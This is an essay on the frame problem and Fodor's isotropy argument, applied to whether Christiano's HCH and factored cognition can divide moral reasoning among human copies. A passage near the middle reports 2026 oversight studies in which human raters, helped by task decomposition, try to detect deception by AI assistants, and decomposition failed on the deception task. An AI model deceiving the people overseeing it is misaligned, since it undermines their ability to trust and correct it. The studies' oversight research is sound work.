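# The Frame Problem and Fodor's Isotropy Argument Against Dividing Belief Revision Among Human Copies

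## The frame problem, factored cognition and HCH

The frame problem is a problem in artificial intelligence and philosophy about how a reasoner can keep its picture of the world up to date without re-examining everything it knows. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a technical difficulty in logic. In the 1980s the philosopher Jerry Fodor used a wider version of it to argue that, when people form beliefs, any belief may turn out to bear on any other. This seems to be a problem for HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined procedure that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed as part of research on making AI systems do what people want. In HCH, a person answers a hard question by handing pieces of it to copies of themselves, who may hand smaller pieces to further copies. If any belief can bear on any other, copies who each see only one piece of a moral question may be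 unable to answer it.

### The frame problem in logic

McCarthy and Hayes wanted to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* shows the difficulty with two rules: after someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour, and after someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden, but the two rules prove only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that the move changed its colour.

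The obvious repair is to add rules about what stays the same, such as a rule that moving an object does not change its colour. Logicians call these rules frame axioms. The trouble is that each action needs one for every property it does not change. With M actions and N properties there are M × N pairs, and almost every pair needs its own axiom because most actions leave most properties unchanged. For example, 20 actions and 50 properties make 1,000 pairs. If each action changes exactly one property, the designer has to write 980 frame axioms in addition to the 20 rules that describe changes.

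People seem to get by with the default assumption that a thing stays as it was unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express a default with open-ended exceptions, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion. But someone who concludes that a moved object kept its colour has to withdraw that conclusion after remembering that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour. Researchers therefore built "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions.

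These logics had difficulties too, and Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes a well-known one, the Yale shooting problem. A system assumes by default that living creatures stay alive and that loaded guns stay loaded. It learns that Fred is alive, that someone loads a gun, and that after a delay someone fires it at Fred. The common-sense conclusion is that Fred dies, which violates only the default that he stays alive. But the system can just as well conclude that the gun came unloaded during the delay and Fred survived, since that also violates only one default.

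Later formalisms handle such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical frame problem as more or less solved. Raymond Reiter's solution even stays within classical logic, though Lormand notes that it does so by making very bold assumptions, such as that the system knows every possible cause of a given kind of effect. A programmer can assume this of a system in a small world with a fixed list of actions, but nobody can assume it of a person.

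### The frame problem for a reasoner with many beliefs

Philosophers took over the name for a question that has little to do with notation. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true as it acts. Fodor asked in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) how a robot's program could determine which beliefs the robot should reconsider after acting. Lormand reports that two AI researchers, Drew McDermott and Hayes himself, protested that such questions were unconnected to the original problem. They were right at least that solving one does not solve the other. Dennett and Fodor's question, the epistemological frame problem, is the one that matters for HCH.

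The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the frame problem with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot stores its knowledge as sentences in a database, including the cup's location, the room's temperature, the date and the teapot's colour. After the robot lifts the cup out, it needs to change the sentence about the cup's location but not the one about the temperature. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot should also update the spoon's location, even though it didn't intend to move the spoon. The robot could check every sentence if it had only a few hundred, but if it knew as much as a person does, it would face an enormous check every time it moved.

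Most symbolic AI programs dealt with this by what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes the entries that the action plainly affects and leaves the rest alone. This makes the computation manageable, and the robot's database still lists the spoon as being in the cupboard. But the strategy gives the robot no way to establish that it has finished revising. Fodor likened this difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

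Which facts are relevant depends on the task, so it isn't enough to tell the robot to check only the relevant ones. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now where the robot can fill it, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that part of the shelf is now empty. A designer could write rules for which facts are relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, which again depends on picking out the relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress in this.

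The epistemological problem is how a reasoner working on a question about bananas could come to suspect that mandolins are relevant. Fast lookup doesn't solve this problem. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but only because somebody typed the two words.

McDermott answered that people miss consequences too, as novice chess players do, so a machine that sometimes misses them is no worse off. Fodor replied that pointing to human limits does not explain where the limit on what to consider should fall, which was the original question. His reply seems fair, but McDermott's answer does lower the standard for the machine. This is relevant to HCH, where the natural comparison is with a fallible person thinking alone.

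Anyone who divides a question among helpers faces a version of the robot's problem, because they divide it before the helpers have found out what matters.

### Modules and central cognition

Fodor thought that some of the mind consists of modules, which avoid this problem because they never have access to most of what the person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features by which he recognised a module, including speed and automatic operation. He treated one of them, encapsulation, as more or less essential. A system is encapsulated to the extent that, while it works, it can use only its input and the information it stores itself.

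The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example. Two horizontal lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads that point outwards and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. The lines look unequal, even to a viewer who has measured them and knows that they are equal, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge.

Encapsulation in this sense is compatible with learning. Adults in some non-Western societies, including hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert, are nearly immune to the illusion, so a lifetime of seeing apparently does shape how vision treats the two lines. What vision cannot do, if Fodor is right, is consult a belief that the viewer acquired a minute ago. (Several philosophers and psychologists doubt that perception is as sealed off as he thought. Some speech sounds, for example, seem to depend on what the listener takes the sentence to mean.)

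Fodor used the term "central cognition" for the processes that fix beliefs and solve problems. He held that these processes are not encapsulated, meaning that a person deciding what to believe can draw on information from any source. Other theorists, such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, think that central cognition is modular too, in a looser sense of "module". If any task requires central cognition, answering a moral question does.

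### How HCH works

Christiano published his description in January 2016 and reissued it in November 2018. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagined a man named Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine to consult. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Each copy can ask several questions, so the copies form a tree in which each copy is a node.

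*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, describes in more detail what a node does. Each human has 15 minutes for one short task. The human sees a workspace containing a question and can write sub-questions into it. A separate copy of the human answers each sub-question, and the answer appears in the workspace. When the human has enough information, they send a reply to whoever asked the question, which ends the task. In the idealised version, sub-answers arrive instantly, so waiting does not use up the 15 minutes.

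Ought's own example is the question of what 351 × 5,019 comes to. One way of running it through three levels looks like this:

| Level | Question the node receives | What the node asks | What the node returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 351 × 5,019? | 300 × 5,019? and 51 × 5,019? | 1,761,669 |
| 2 | 300 × 5,019? | 3 × 5,019? | 1,505,700 |
| 2 | 51 × 5,019? | 50 × 5,019? | 255,969 |
| 3 | 3 × 5,019? | nothing | 15,057 |
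| 3 | 50 × 5,019? | nothing | 250,950 |

The node at the top adds two numbers and never sees the work at level 3. The node that multiplies 3 by 5,019 doesn't know that anyone is asking about 351. Every node starts with everything Hugh knew before the procedure began, including English, arithmetic and his moral opinions, but no node remembers what another has read or concluded. Anything a node notices but leaves out of its reply is lost to the rest of the tree.

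This ignorance does no harm in multiplication, because the rules of arithmetic specify in advance which smaller products matter and how to combine them. A moral question has no such rules, so a node has to judge which subquestions to ask and what information to include in them.

Readers of Christiano's post asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes every question on, there is an endless chain of Hughs who do no work. One commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can himself and split up only the questions that are too complicated for him. A Hugh faced with a mathematical conjecture might see that three lemmas would prove it and ask for each lemma separately, and a copy working on one of them might do the same. Christiano accepted that where the recursion does not end in this way, the definition no longer picks out a single procedure, and someone would then have to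 rule out the bad procedures.

### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, which the multiplication example illustrates, every question goes to a fresh copy. Strong HCH, a later extension by Christiano, lets a node return to a copy it has already consulted. In Ought's description, a node that asks a question gets back an answer and a pointer to the copy that gave it, in the state of mind it had reached. The node can use the pointer to send a follow-up message, and the copy will remember the earlier exchange.

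A pointer is a label that stands for something without displaying it. A node can open the pointer to see its contents or pass it along unopened. Ought introduced pointers to data for tasks like sorting a list of a million items, which nobody could even read in 15 minutes. Pointers to other nodes are more relevant here. The top node can give the copy working on one part of a problem a pointer to the copy who worked on another part. This connects the two parts, but only if some node thinks to pass the pointer on.

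Strong HCH is harder than weak HCH to imitate with real people, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume from it several times. Ought works around this by letting a different worker continue from the written workspace, accepting the loss of anything the first worker had in mind but did not write down.

### Why Christiano proposed it

Christiano wanted a precise statement of what a person would conclude after thinking as well as they possibly could. He wrote that HCH was the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though it had plenty of problems. An earlier version, quoted in *Epistemology of HCH*, defined "considered judgment" as what a person would conclude after spending a few days on a question with all the usual tools, such as experiment and conversation, plus an oracle that reports their own considered judgment on any other question. The essay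 also compares HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that an AI should aim at what someone would want if they had all the facts, had time to weigh every option and understood their own biases. HCH at least has a structure, whereas the older proposal doesn't say how anyone would compute its target.

AI developers can also use the structure as a training target. Christiano listed versions that a machine could implement. In one, an algorithm learns to predict what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a system learns to maximise its rating from a person who can use its help in judging it. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, HCH is the ideal behind two schemes for supervising AI, iterated amplification and debate. In iterated amplification, developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person assisted by copies of the model's previous version.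 In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

Christiano hoped that such systems would be as capable as their underlying algorithms and still reflect the person's judgement. He said he did not know whether they would, and he saw a tension between the two hopes, since a more cautious person makes the system less capable.

HCH is an ideal that nobody has built. It requires unlimited copies of one person, and no time can pass for a copy while the copies below it work. Another commenter asked Christiano what he would expect from ten levels of humans, each person having one day to think and ten questions to ask the level below. That tree has about 1.1 billion nodes and contains roughly three million years of one person's working days. Christiano guessed that it could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity if the nodes could use pointers, but said that most people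 were less optimistic. The commenter agreed with them, because a day is too short for anyone to become fluent in calculus and nobody in the tree has longer.

### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described moral judgement at its best as reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when they have adjusted their judgements about particular cases, their general principles and their background beliefs until they all fit together. Suppose someone believes that doctors should save as many lives as they can, but is also sure that a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to provide organs for five others. To resolve the conflict, they might qualify the principle, give up the judgement about the surgeon, or notice that both depend on a belief about what makes people willing to enter hospitals. Changing any of these may create a conflict with another of their views, in which case they have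 to go back and revise again.

An "enlightened judgment" on an open moral question would presumably have to survive this kind of adjustment, though Christiano did not define HCH in these terms. In HCH, the nodes making the adjustments would all know Hugh's original beliefs, but each would see only some of the changes made since.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is the practical counterpart of HCH. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes it as breaking the thinking behind a difficult question into "small, mostly context-free pieces" that individuals can supervise without knowing the big picture. The term also names the hypothesis that hard problems can be solved this way, and how much HCH could do depends on some form of that hypothesis. To test the idea with people, Ought built software, including Mosaic, an app in which several users answer questions recursively.

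Eight years later, researchers who study human oversight of AI still treat the matter as unsettled. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts, spotting unsafe plans and detecting deception by AI systems. In one condition, a model split each task into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the human rater. The majority answer of three raters was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. However, on the items that the comparison model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, which means the raters caught fewer of the machine's mistakes.

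This is only weak evidence about division itself. On one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers, and the study's records do not show that the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. An earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues discuss, provides more direct evidence. Dividing the task helped people with factual questions and reading comprehension, but failed completely when they had to tell whether an AI assistant was being deceptive. The subtasks identified what a conversation was about, but when the model divided the task, it left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was what the raters were supposed to find out. Shi and colleagues consider it an open problem which tasks can usefully be divided and how to keep the overall purpose in view when dividing them.

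## Fodor's argument that any belief can bear on any other

Fodor had little direct evidence about how people arrive at their beliefs, so he used science as a model. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) described scientific discovery as ordinary thinking "writ large". Science is a convenient model because scientists gather data and draw inferences in public, as the psychologist Barry Schwartz noted in a commentary printed with the précis.

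### The argument in steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument of *The Modularity of Mind* as a numbered proof. With the premise about science written in, it goes roughly like this:

1. When scientists judge how well the evidence supports a hypothesis, anything they know may turn out to matter (confirmation is isotropic), and the answer depends partly on features of their whole body of beliefs (confirmation is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine).
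2. People form ordinary beliefs in much the same way.
3. An encapsulated system can use only a fixed part of what the person knows, so it cannot form beliefs in this way.
4. Central cognition is what forms beliefs, so central cognition is not encapsulated.
5. Modules are encapsulated, so central cognition is not modular.

Step 3 is close to true by definition. Carruthers avoids the conclusion at step 5 because his looser sense of "module" does not require encapsulation as Fodor defined it. The encyclopedia points out that this does not refute the original argument. Steps 1 and 2 are the premises to worry about for anyone who wants to divide up a moral question.

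To illustrate step 1, Fodor wrote that in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only someone could think of a way to connect them. For example, a fact about photosynthesis in algae might turn out to bear on a hypothesis in astrophysics. He did not describe an actual case, but other philosophers have found some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions links between astronomy and archaeology, and between solar physics and evolutionary theory.

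The physics of the sun once seemed to count against Darwin's theory. In the 1860s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, which seemed too short a time for natural selection to have produced the living species. Nobody yet knew that nuclear reactions heat the sun. A naturalist listing everything relevant to the origin of species in 1859 would probably not have included the sun's source of heat.

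Understanding ordinary language also depends on scattered knowledge. The psychologist K. I. Forster recalled an example from a 1963 article by Fodor and Jerrold Katz. Horseshoes are shoes for horses, but alligator shoes are shoes made from alligators. A listener gets this right by knowing that horses wear shoes and alligators don't, and that people make shoes out of alligators but not out of horses. Since almost any fact might settle some ambiguity, Katz and Fodor concluded that a complete theory of how people resolve ambiguities would have to include all human knowledge.

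*Holism Without Tears* (McClamrock, 1989) gives an example closer to a moral question. Someone learns which brand of coffee they are drinking. They believe that a friend bought it and that all decent people are boycotting that brand, so they conclude that the friend is not a decent person and that they should not let this friend talk them into voting Republican. The brand bears on the vote only through the drinker's other beliefs, such as the one about the boycott. If one helper only identified the coffee and another only thought about the election, neither would have reason to think the brand mattered to the vote.

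### What isotropy does and does not claim

Fodor's isotropy claim is only that nobody can rule out a belief as irrelevant in advance. Whether a belief matters depends on what else the person believes, and they may not have connected those beliefs yet.

Isotropy means that any belief can bear on any other, not that every belief matters every time. On most days the coffee has nothing to do with the vote, and most of what a voter believes about cooking or geography never will. Fodor could accept this, and the frame problem depends on it. If every belief mattered to every question, a reasoner wouldn't have to pick out the relevant ones and would only need enough time to go through them all. The problem is hard because only a few beliefs matter and nothing marks which ones they are.

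Scientists prefer hypotheses that are simple, plausible and conservative, where a conservative hypothesis lets them keep most of what they already believe. Fodor's Quinean claim is that a hypothesis has these virtues because of how it relates to the whole body of scientific belief. He used the algae again to distinguish the two claims. Two astrophysical theories might make the same predictions about algae and about everything else anyone can think of to test. No further fact about algae would then decide between them, but one might still have better support because it is simpler.

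This is a stronger claim than isotropy. If support depends on the whole system, then a change to any belief might alter it, so the Quinean claim implies isotropy, but not vice versa. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the two properties with a telephone system, which is isotropic because any phone can call any other, and Quinean because whether a call goes through depends on the load across the whole network. A network in which each pair of phones had its own line would be isotropic but not Quinean.

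The difference affects how work can be divided. If belief formation is isotropic but not Quinean, each question can be settled by some list of beliefs, perhaps a short one. Finding the list may be hard, but a helper who received it could do the rest without knowing anything else. If belief formation is also Quinean, even a perfect list of relevant facts may not be enough, because somebody still has to judge how well each possible answer fits with the rest of what is believed.

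### Hamlet's problem

Suppose the coffee drinker has worked out what the coffee implies about the friend. They could still ask who started the boycott, whether the friend had heard of it, or whether a bad person can give good political advice. Any of these questions might change their vote, and so might something they haven't thought of. To be sure they could safely stop, they would have to know that nothing they had left out would change their mind, and they can't know that without thinking about what they left out.

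According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem viewed from an engineer's perspective". An engineer has to build in some rule for when the machine stops deliberating.

People usually stop thinking because they run out of time or feel sure enough. In HCH, each node stops after 15 minutes. This limit ends the thinking but gives the thinker no evidence that 15 minutes was enough. A person who thinks alone until a deadline also lacks that evidence, so Hamlet's problem is not by itself a reason to prefer one undivided thinker to a tree of copies.

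### Fridgeons

A reasoner could justify stopping by assuming that most things stay the same whatever anybody does. It could then check the few likely changes and take the rest for granted. Fodor attacked this idea in 1987 with an invented property, being a "fridgeon". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a particle is a fridgeon exactly when Fodor's fridge is running. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, then switching on one fridge changes an astronomical number of things.

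Fridgeons cause no difficulty in logic, because one short rule covers all of them. But the example shows that whether "most things stay the same" is true depends on which properties we count. Everyone would leave fridgeons out, but it is hard to state the principle that excludes them and keeps colour and position.

The encyclopedia compares this with a puzzle about induction that Nelson Goodman raised in 1954. Goodman made up the word "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every emerald that people find to be green before the date is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", although the first implies that emeralds will be blue after the date. Both puzzles show that a rule of inference that works well with ordinary concepts can fail badly with strange ones.

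Fridgeons seem a smaller worry for HCH than Hamlet's problem. The nodes are all copies of Hugh and use his concepts, so none will spend its 15 minutes on fridgeons. Ethics may have a milder version of the problem, though, since people sometimes disagree about which features of an act should count at all.

### Fodor's First Law

Fodor drew a pessimistic conclusion for psychology, which he jokingly called the "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science": the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it. A global process is sensitive to the whole belief system, as isotropic and Quinean processes are. He reasoned that scientists succeed when they can isolate simple parts of nature that behave much the same on their own as they do as part of a larger system. They can do this with modules, but he thought they could not with central cognition.

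Rey objected that people understand plenty of systems that are both isotropic and Quinean. In an American election, for example, anyone can in principle run, and the result depends on a property of the entire electorate, such as how the majority voted. We can even imagine a mind of this kind that anyone could understand. It would call up its beliefs at random for revision, and which ones it revised would depend on how much memory the whole result took up. Such a mind would be stupid, however, and Rey thinks we need to explain how people use everything they know so intelligently. This seems right, and it means that a process can be global and still be intelligible.

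The psychologist Sam Glucksberg objected that researchers had made progress on memory and on how people play chess, though neither is modular. Fodor doubted this and said that the best chess machines of the day relied on "big, fast, boring memory searches". In 1991 he explained that he thought a psychology of central cognition was possible in principle, but that some key ideas were missing and nothing would help until somebody had them.

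The First Law is about understanding, not performance. People think without knowing how they do it, so the law doesn't show that a tree of people, or a machine, must think badly.

### What Fodor added in 2000 and 2008

Fodor returned to the argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), where he attacked the version of evolutionary psychology that Steven Pinker had popularised. In *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, Wilson (2004) picks out two of the book's arguments.

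The first concerns how computers work. Fodor held that a computation responds only to a sentence's local features, meaning its parts and how they are arranged. Simplicity is not a local feature. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, although the sentence is the same in both cases. A process that uses only the sentence therefore cannot determine how much the belief complicates a plan. Ludwig and Schneider (2008) call this the Globality Problem.

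In *Yes, It Does*, Schneider separates this difficulty (roughly the Quinean claim) from the problem of how people work out what is relevant (roughly isotropy). Schneider considers the first a "non-problem" and the second a serious research issue, though not one that justifies Fodor's pessimism.

Fodor's other argument, the input problem, opposes the view that the mind consists entirely of modules. Each module handles only its own kind of input, so something has to determine which inputs belong to which module. Whatever does this has to handle a wider range of inputs than the module it serves, so it is less modular. In HCH, the node that writes the subquestions does the corresponding job.

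Wilson answers that the input problem shows only that some parts of the mind are less modular than others. He also points out that if every module must get its input from something less specialised, the systems nearest the senses should be the least specialised of all. This is odd, because those systems are Fodor's best examples of modules.

Fodor's position had changed little by 2008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his books from 2000 and 2008 for the claims that central cognition is not encapsulated and that appeals to human limits do not solve the frame problem.

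### Is thinking like science?

In his 1985 reply to commentators, Fodor called the book a "potboiler" and said that most of its arguments, like its evidence, were there for illustration. He did not claim to have proved his case, and step 2 in particular rests on little more than the resemblance between how a person makes up their mind and how a scientific community does.

Carruthers thinks the resemblance is poor. In *On Fodor's Problem*, he points out that science is public and social, that scientists rely on books, records and diagrams, and that science changes over months, years or even centuries. A person's thoughts are private, often have no outside support, and take seconds or minutes. So there is no reason to expect one unaided person to do what science does. Pinker similarly objected in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, his reply to Fodor, that Fodor had equated inference to the best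 explanation with what scientists have accumulated over millennia.

Carruthers grants that these differences make Fodor's problem easier without removing it. People still combine ideas from unrelated subjects, as when someone who has been thinking about thoughts, then horses and then a landslide wonders what led from one to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise holds that central cognition is hard to deny some degree of globality, and that the argument needs no more than that. If so, the objection weakens the Quinean claim about individual people more than it weakens isotropy. (It also applies less to HCH than to a lone thinker, since HCH has many contributors who write their answers down.)

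The psychologist John Morton made the same distinction. He agreed that beliefs are isotropic, and allowed that reading Fodor's book could conceivably affect what someone had for lunch. He thought it reasonably clear that science is Quinean, and equally clear that people's beliefs, in practice, are not. People remember selectively and contradict themselves, and he saw no reason to think that they consult everything relevant when they make up their minds. He cited Bekerian and Bowers (1983), who showed that the conditions under which people retrieve a memory influence which of two contradictory beliefs they come up with.

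Schwartz also thought that central cognition is global in principle but surely less so in practice. He warned that psychologists who study reasoning in the laboratory usually decide in advance which facts the task involves, as programmers do for their programs. This solves the hardest part of the problem for the subject, so the researchers may think they have learned more about central cognition than they have. Fodor said he largely agreed with Schwartz. The warning applies equally to any experiment that gives people or machines a question already divided into suitable parts.

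Wilson also objects that Fodor starts from the role of simplicity and conservatism in accounts of rationality. Those accounts set standards for good reasoning, which people with limited time can at best approximate, so they don't show how people actually reason. This is a fair criticism of Fodor's psychology, but it is less help to a defender of HCH, because Christiano meant HCH to capture a person's best judgement. If good moral reasoning has to fit a person's beliefs as a whole, as reflective equilibrium seems to require, then a tree that cannot achieve this falls short of its purpose, even if most people fall short too.

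Someone who says that science is holistic might be talking about how scientists should weigh evidence, what a whole discipline achieves over decades, or what one researcher does in an afternoon. In *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, Fuller and Samuels (2014) argue that philosophers have failed to distinguish different types of theory of scientific inference, and that Fodor confused several distinct claims about holism as a result. They also propose other ways of relating theories of science to everyday thought.

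Chow (2016), in *Fodor on Global Cognition and Scientific Inference*, defends the analogy against them and argues that they and others overlooked subtleties in what Fodor said. However, Chow also changes the analogy, concluding that everyday thinking resembles scientific inference, "but not precisely in the way Fodor claims it is".

### Glymour's reply and Fodor's response

The philosopher Clark Glymour questioned step 1. He thought the striking thing about people is that they learn *not* to be holistic. Astrophysicists never cite facts about plants, except as a joke, and Glymour challenged Fodor to find a twentieth-century paper in which "someone not crazed" worried whether astrophysics was consistent with botany. He accepted that scientists can notice a conflict between remote subjects, such as astrophysics and evolution on Earth, and revise their theories. On his view, scientists learn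 to treat most fields as isolated from one another, but can stop doing so when they have to.

Glymour also suggested how scientists might keep their beliefs consistent without comparing everything with everything. Some theories, such as psychoanalysis and physics, cannot contradict each other because they share no vocabulary. Others connect only at certain points. A new theory of fundamental particles has to agree with quantum theory, but nobody needs to check it separately against organic chemistry and pharmacology, because it can affect them only through quantum theory. If ten theories were connected only through an eleventh, ten checks would replace the 45 needed to compare the ten in pairs. Glymour thought that simplicity works the same way, since astrophysics can make botany more complicated only by forcing botanists to accept some new conclusion.

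Fodor agreed that it would be absurd to suppose that scientists survey every field before they accept a hypothesis, but he did not think this refuted holism. He held that all those background beliefs still have to "make their presence felt without each standing up and being counted", and that nobody knew how this happened. Someone also has to decide which of Glymour's connections between theories to follow on a given occasion and, if a conflict turns up, which theory to revise. Fodor said this was the frame problem again. He allowed that Glymour's approach might work, and guessed that it would take a couple of hundred years to find out.

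Isotropy is compatible with scientists ignoring most of science most of the time, so Glymour's challenge does not count against it. His suggestion about connections threatens the Quinean claim more, because it would let someone judge consistency and simplicity while looking at only part of what is known. Kelvin's case fits this suggestion rather well. Solar physics affected biology through a single quantity, the length of time available for evolution, and a biologist could have taken that number from a physicist without learning any physics. But the biologist would have needed to know to ask for it. Physicists and chemists have spent centuries working out how their subjects connect, whereas someone who faces an open moral question may have to discover the connections while trying to answer it.

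## Whether using all one's beliefs requires an undivided processor

If Fodor is right that any belief may bear on any other, then no single encapsulated part of the mind can form all of a person's beliefs, because something relevant might lie outside its reach. That doesn't rule out a group of such parts doing so together. No clerk in a tax office has read every file, yet the office can use any of its files if the clerks can get each one to whoever needs it. Several of Fodor's critics accept his premise, at least for the sake of argument, and try to explain how a divided mind could do this.

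### Finding a belief and knowing that it matters

Fodor was worried partly about quantity, writing in 2000 that a person's entire set of beliefs is "vastly too large a space to have to search" just to decide whether clouds mean they should take an umbrella. Carruthers agrees that a processor with access to all of someone's beliefs would face more combinations than it could manage. Carruthers concludes that the mind must consist of modules, whereas Fodor concludes that nobody knows how central cognition works.

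Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, doubt the assumption the two share. The time a search takes depends on how the store is organised. A program that checks items one after another needs up to a billion checks to find one item in a billion. If the items are sorted in a balanced binary tree, each comparison rules out about half of the remaining items, so searching *n* items takes only about log₂ *n* comparisons, or about 30 for a billion. This is why a search engine can cover billions of pages in a fraction of a second.

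A good index removes the worry that there are too many beliefs to search, but not the worry about how to tell which ones are relevant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of bananas and mandolins shows. A naturalist in the 1860s with a perfect index to physics would still have had no reason to look up the age of the sun.

Shanahan and Baars also recognise the difficulty that a relevant belief may be only implicit, meaning that it follows from things the person believes but the person has not yet drawn the conclusion. The coffee drinker's conclusion about their friend follows from three beliefs together: which brand it is, who bought it and who is boycotting it. Only 1,000 beliefs give about 166 million combinations of three, and an index of single beliefs lists none of these combinations.

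They answer that nobody draws all the consequences of what they believe, and that how many a reasoner draws is a separate question from how it selects relevant information at all. This seems a little too quick, because on an open question much of what matters may be only implicit in the reasoner's beliefs. Otherwise somebody would probably have settled it already.

### Local processes that receive the right hypothesis

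McClamrock starts with perception, which Fodor thought was modular. Most people who look at a certain picture of dark blotches see nothing in particular. If someone tells them it shows a Dalmatian sniffing the ground, they usually see the dog, and they can then report things nobody told them, such as which paw is furthest forward. Their new belief has changed what they see, so vision does not seem to be encapsulated.

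McClamrock thinks it might be, and explains the effect by priming. People recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen the word "nurse", because the first word prepares the system for the second. He suggests people can also prime their vision from the inside. After hearing about the Dalmatian, the viewer forms an image of a dog and passes it to the visual system as a hypothesis to test. The visual system still uses only the light that reaches the eye, its own rules and this one extra input. It has no access to the viewer's reasons for expecting a dog.

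Any belief could have supplied those reasons. A walker who has read that a path is full of dangerous animals will probably prime their vision to detect lurking shapes, and so might a walker who has inferred the danger from the price of the hotel. The visual process therefore uses only limited information directly, but anything the person believes can affect it indirectly.

McClamrock offers this only as a possibility, and the evidence he cites is suggestive. Cooper and Shepard (1973) showed people a symbol twice and asked whether the second was the same as the first or its mirror image. People answered more slowly when the second symbol was tilted, unless they knew the angle beforehand and had time to rotate the first one in their heads.

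McClamrock then extends the idea from perception to thought. He suggests that people may think about different subjects in separate domains, each of which uses results from the others without taking in what those results meant there. Computer programs work like this. An arithmetic subroutine can multiply 24 by 19 without any information about whether the answer is a price or a distance. In his words, data are passed between domains but "interpretive roles are not."

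A mind organised in this way would be what the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable. In a nearly decomposable system, the links within each component are stronger than the links between components, though the latter still matter. A company is an example, since people in the purchasing department mostly deal with one another but sometimes need to hear from sales. (Bayesian networks, in which beliefs affect one another through a limited set of links, give a related idea a mathematical form.)

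A nearly decomposable system can still be isotropic. Little information usually passes between its parts, but any part may occasionally need information from any other. A small exchange can supply a decisive fact, as when biologists took a single number, the estimated age of the Earth, from Kelvin. McClamrock therefore seems right that Fodor's premise does not rule out a mind made of local processes.

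McClamrock's account is less helpful on how the right fact gets across the link. He grants that what a person primes their vision with can depend on anything they believe. For vision, Fodor can reply that central cognition makes this choice, through the very process he said nobody understood. But if central cognition is itself a set of domains, nothing else is left to choose for them. The domains have to supply one another, and McClamrock does not explain how one would come to send what another needs.

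McClamrock reports that Fodor replied, in conversation, that his real worry was practical. If background beliefs can influence a component, psychologists will find it hard to study that component in isolation. McClamrock concedes this. The problem is serious for someone trying to identify the parts of an existing mind, but less serious for someone who is designing a divided system and can record what passes between its parts.

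### Accepting anything while consulting little

Carruthers thinks that the word "encapsulated" covers several properties, and that only one of them is needed to keep computation manageable:

- **Input encapsulation:** a system accepts only certain kinds of input, as colour vision does.
- **A fixed procedure:** nothing the person learns changes the steps that the system follows.
- **A limited database:** the system can draw on only a small store of information while it works.

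A fixed procedure doesn't save effort by itself, because it might require the system to consult all of the person's beliefs at once. A system also doesn't need restricted input to be fast. It could take any thought as input, provided it consulted little in processing it. For example, a proofreader with a dictionary can check the spelling of a book on any subject.

Isotropy, in Fodor's sense, requires only that any belief be able to enter belief revision somewhere, so no one part of the process has to hold all the beliefs.

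Something must then combine what the parts produce, and Carruthers proposes that language does this. Suppose one system produces the thought "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another produces "The toy is by the blue wall". Both sentences refer to the same toy and the same wall, so the language system can insert "blue" into the first to get "The toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left". The person says this silently, and the system that understands speech processes it like something heard and sends it back to all the modules, which draw further conclusions from it. A second mechanism, which Carruthers calls the supposer, produces new sentences from similarities and past associations. For example, a child who notices that a banana is shaped like a telephone handset might pretend to phone grandma with it.

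A mind also has to decide which of these sentences to believe. People infer the best explanation by weighing such things as simplicity, relevance and centrality, which depend on whole sets of beliefs. Fodor thinks that modules cannot do this, and Clarke suggests in *The Mind Almost Works That Way* that this is perhaps Fodor's central objection to theories that the mind is modular throughout.

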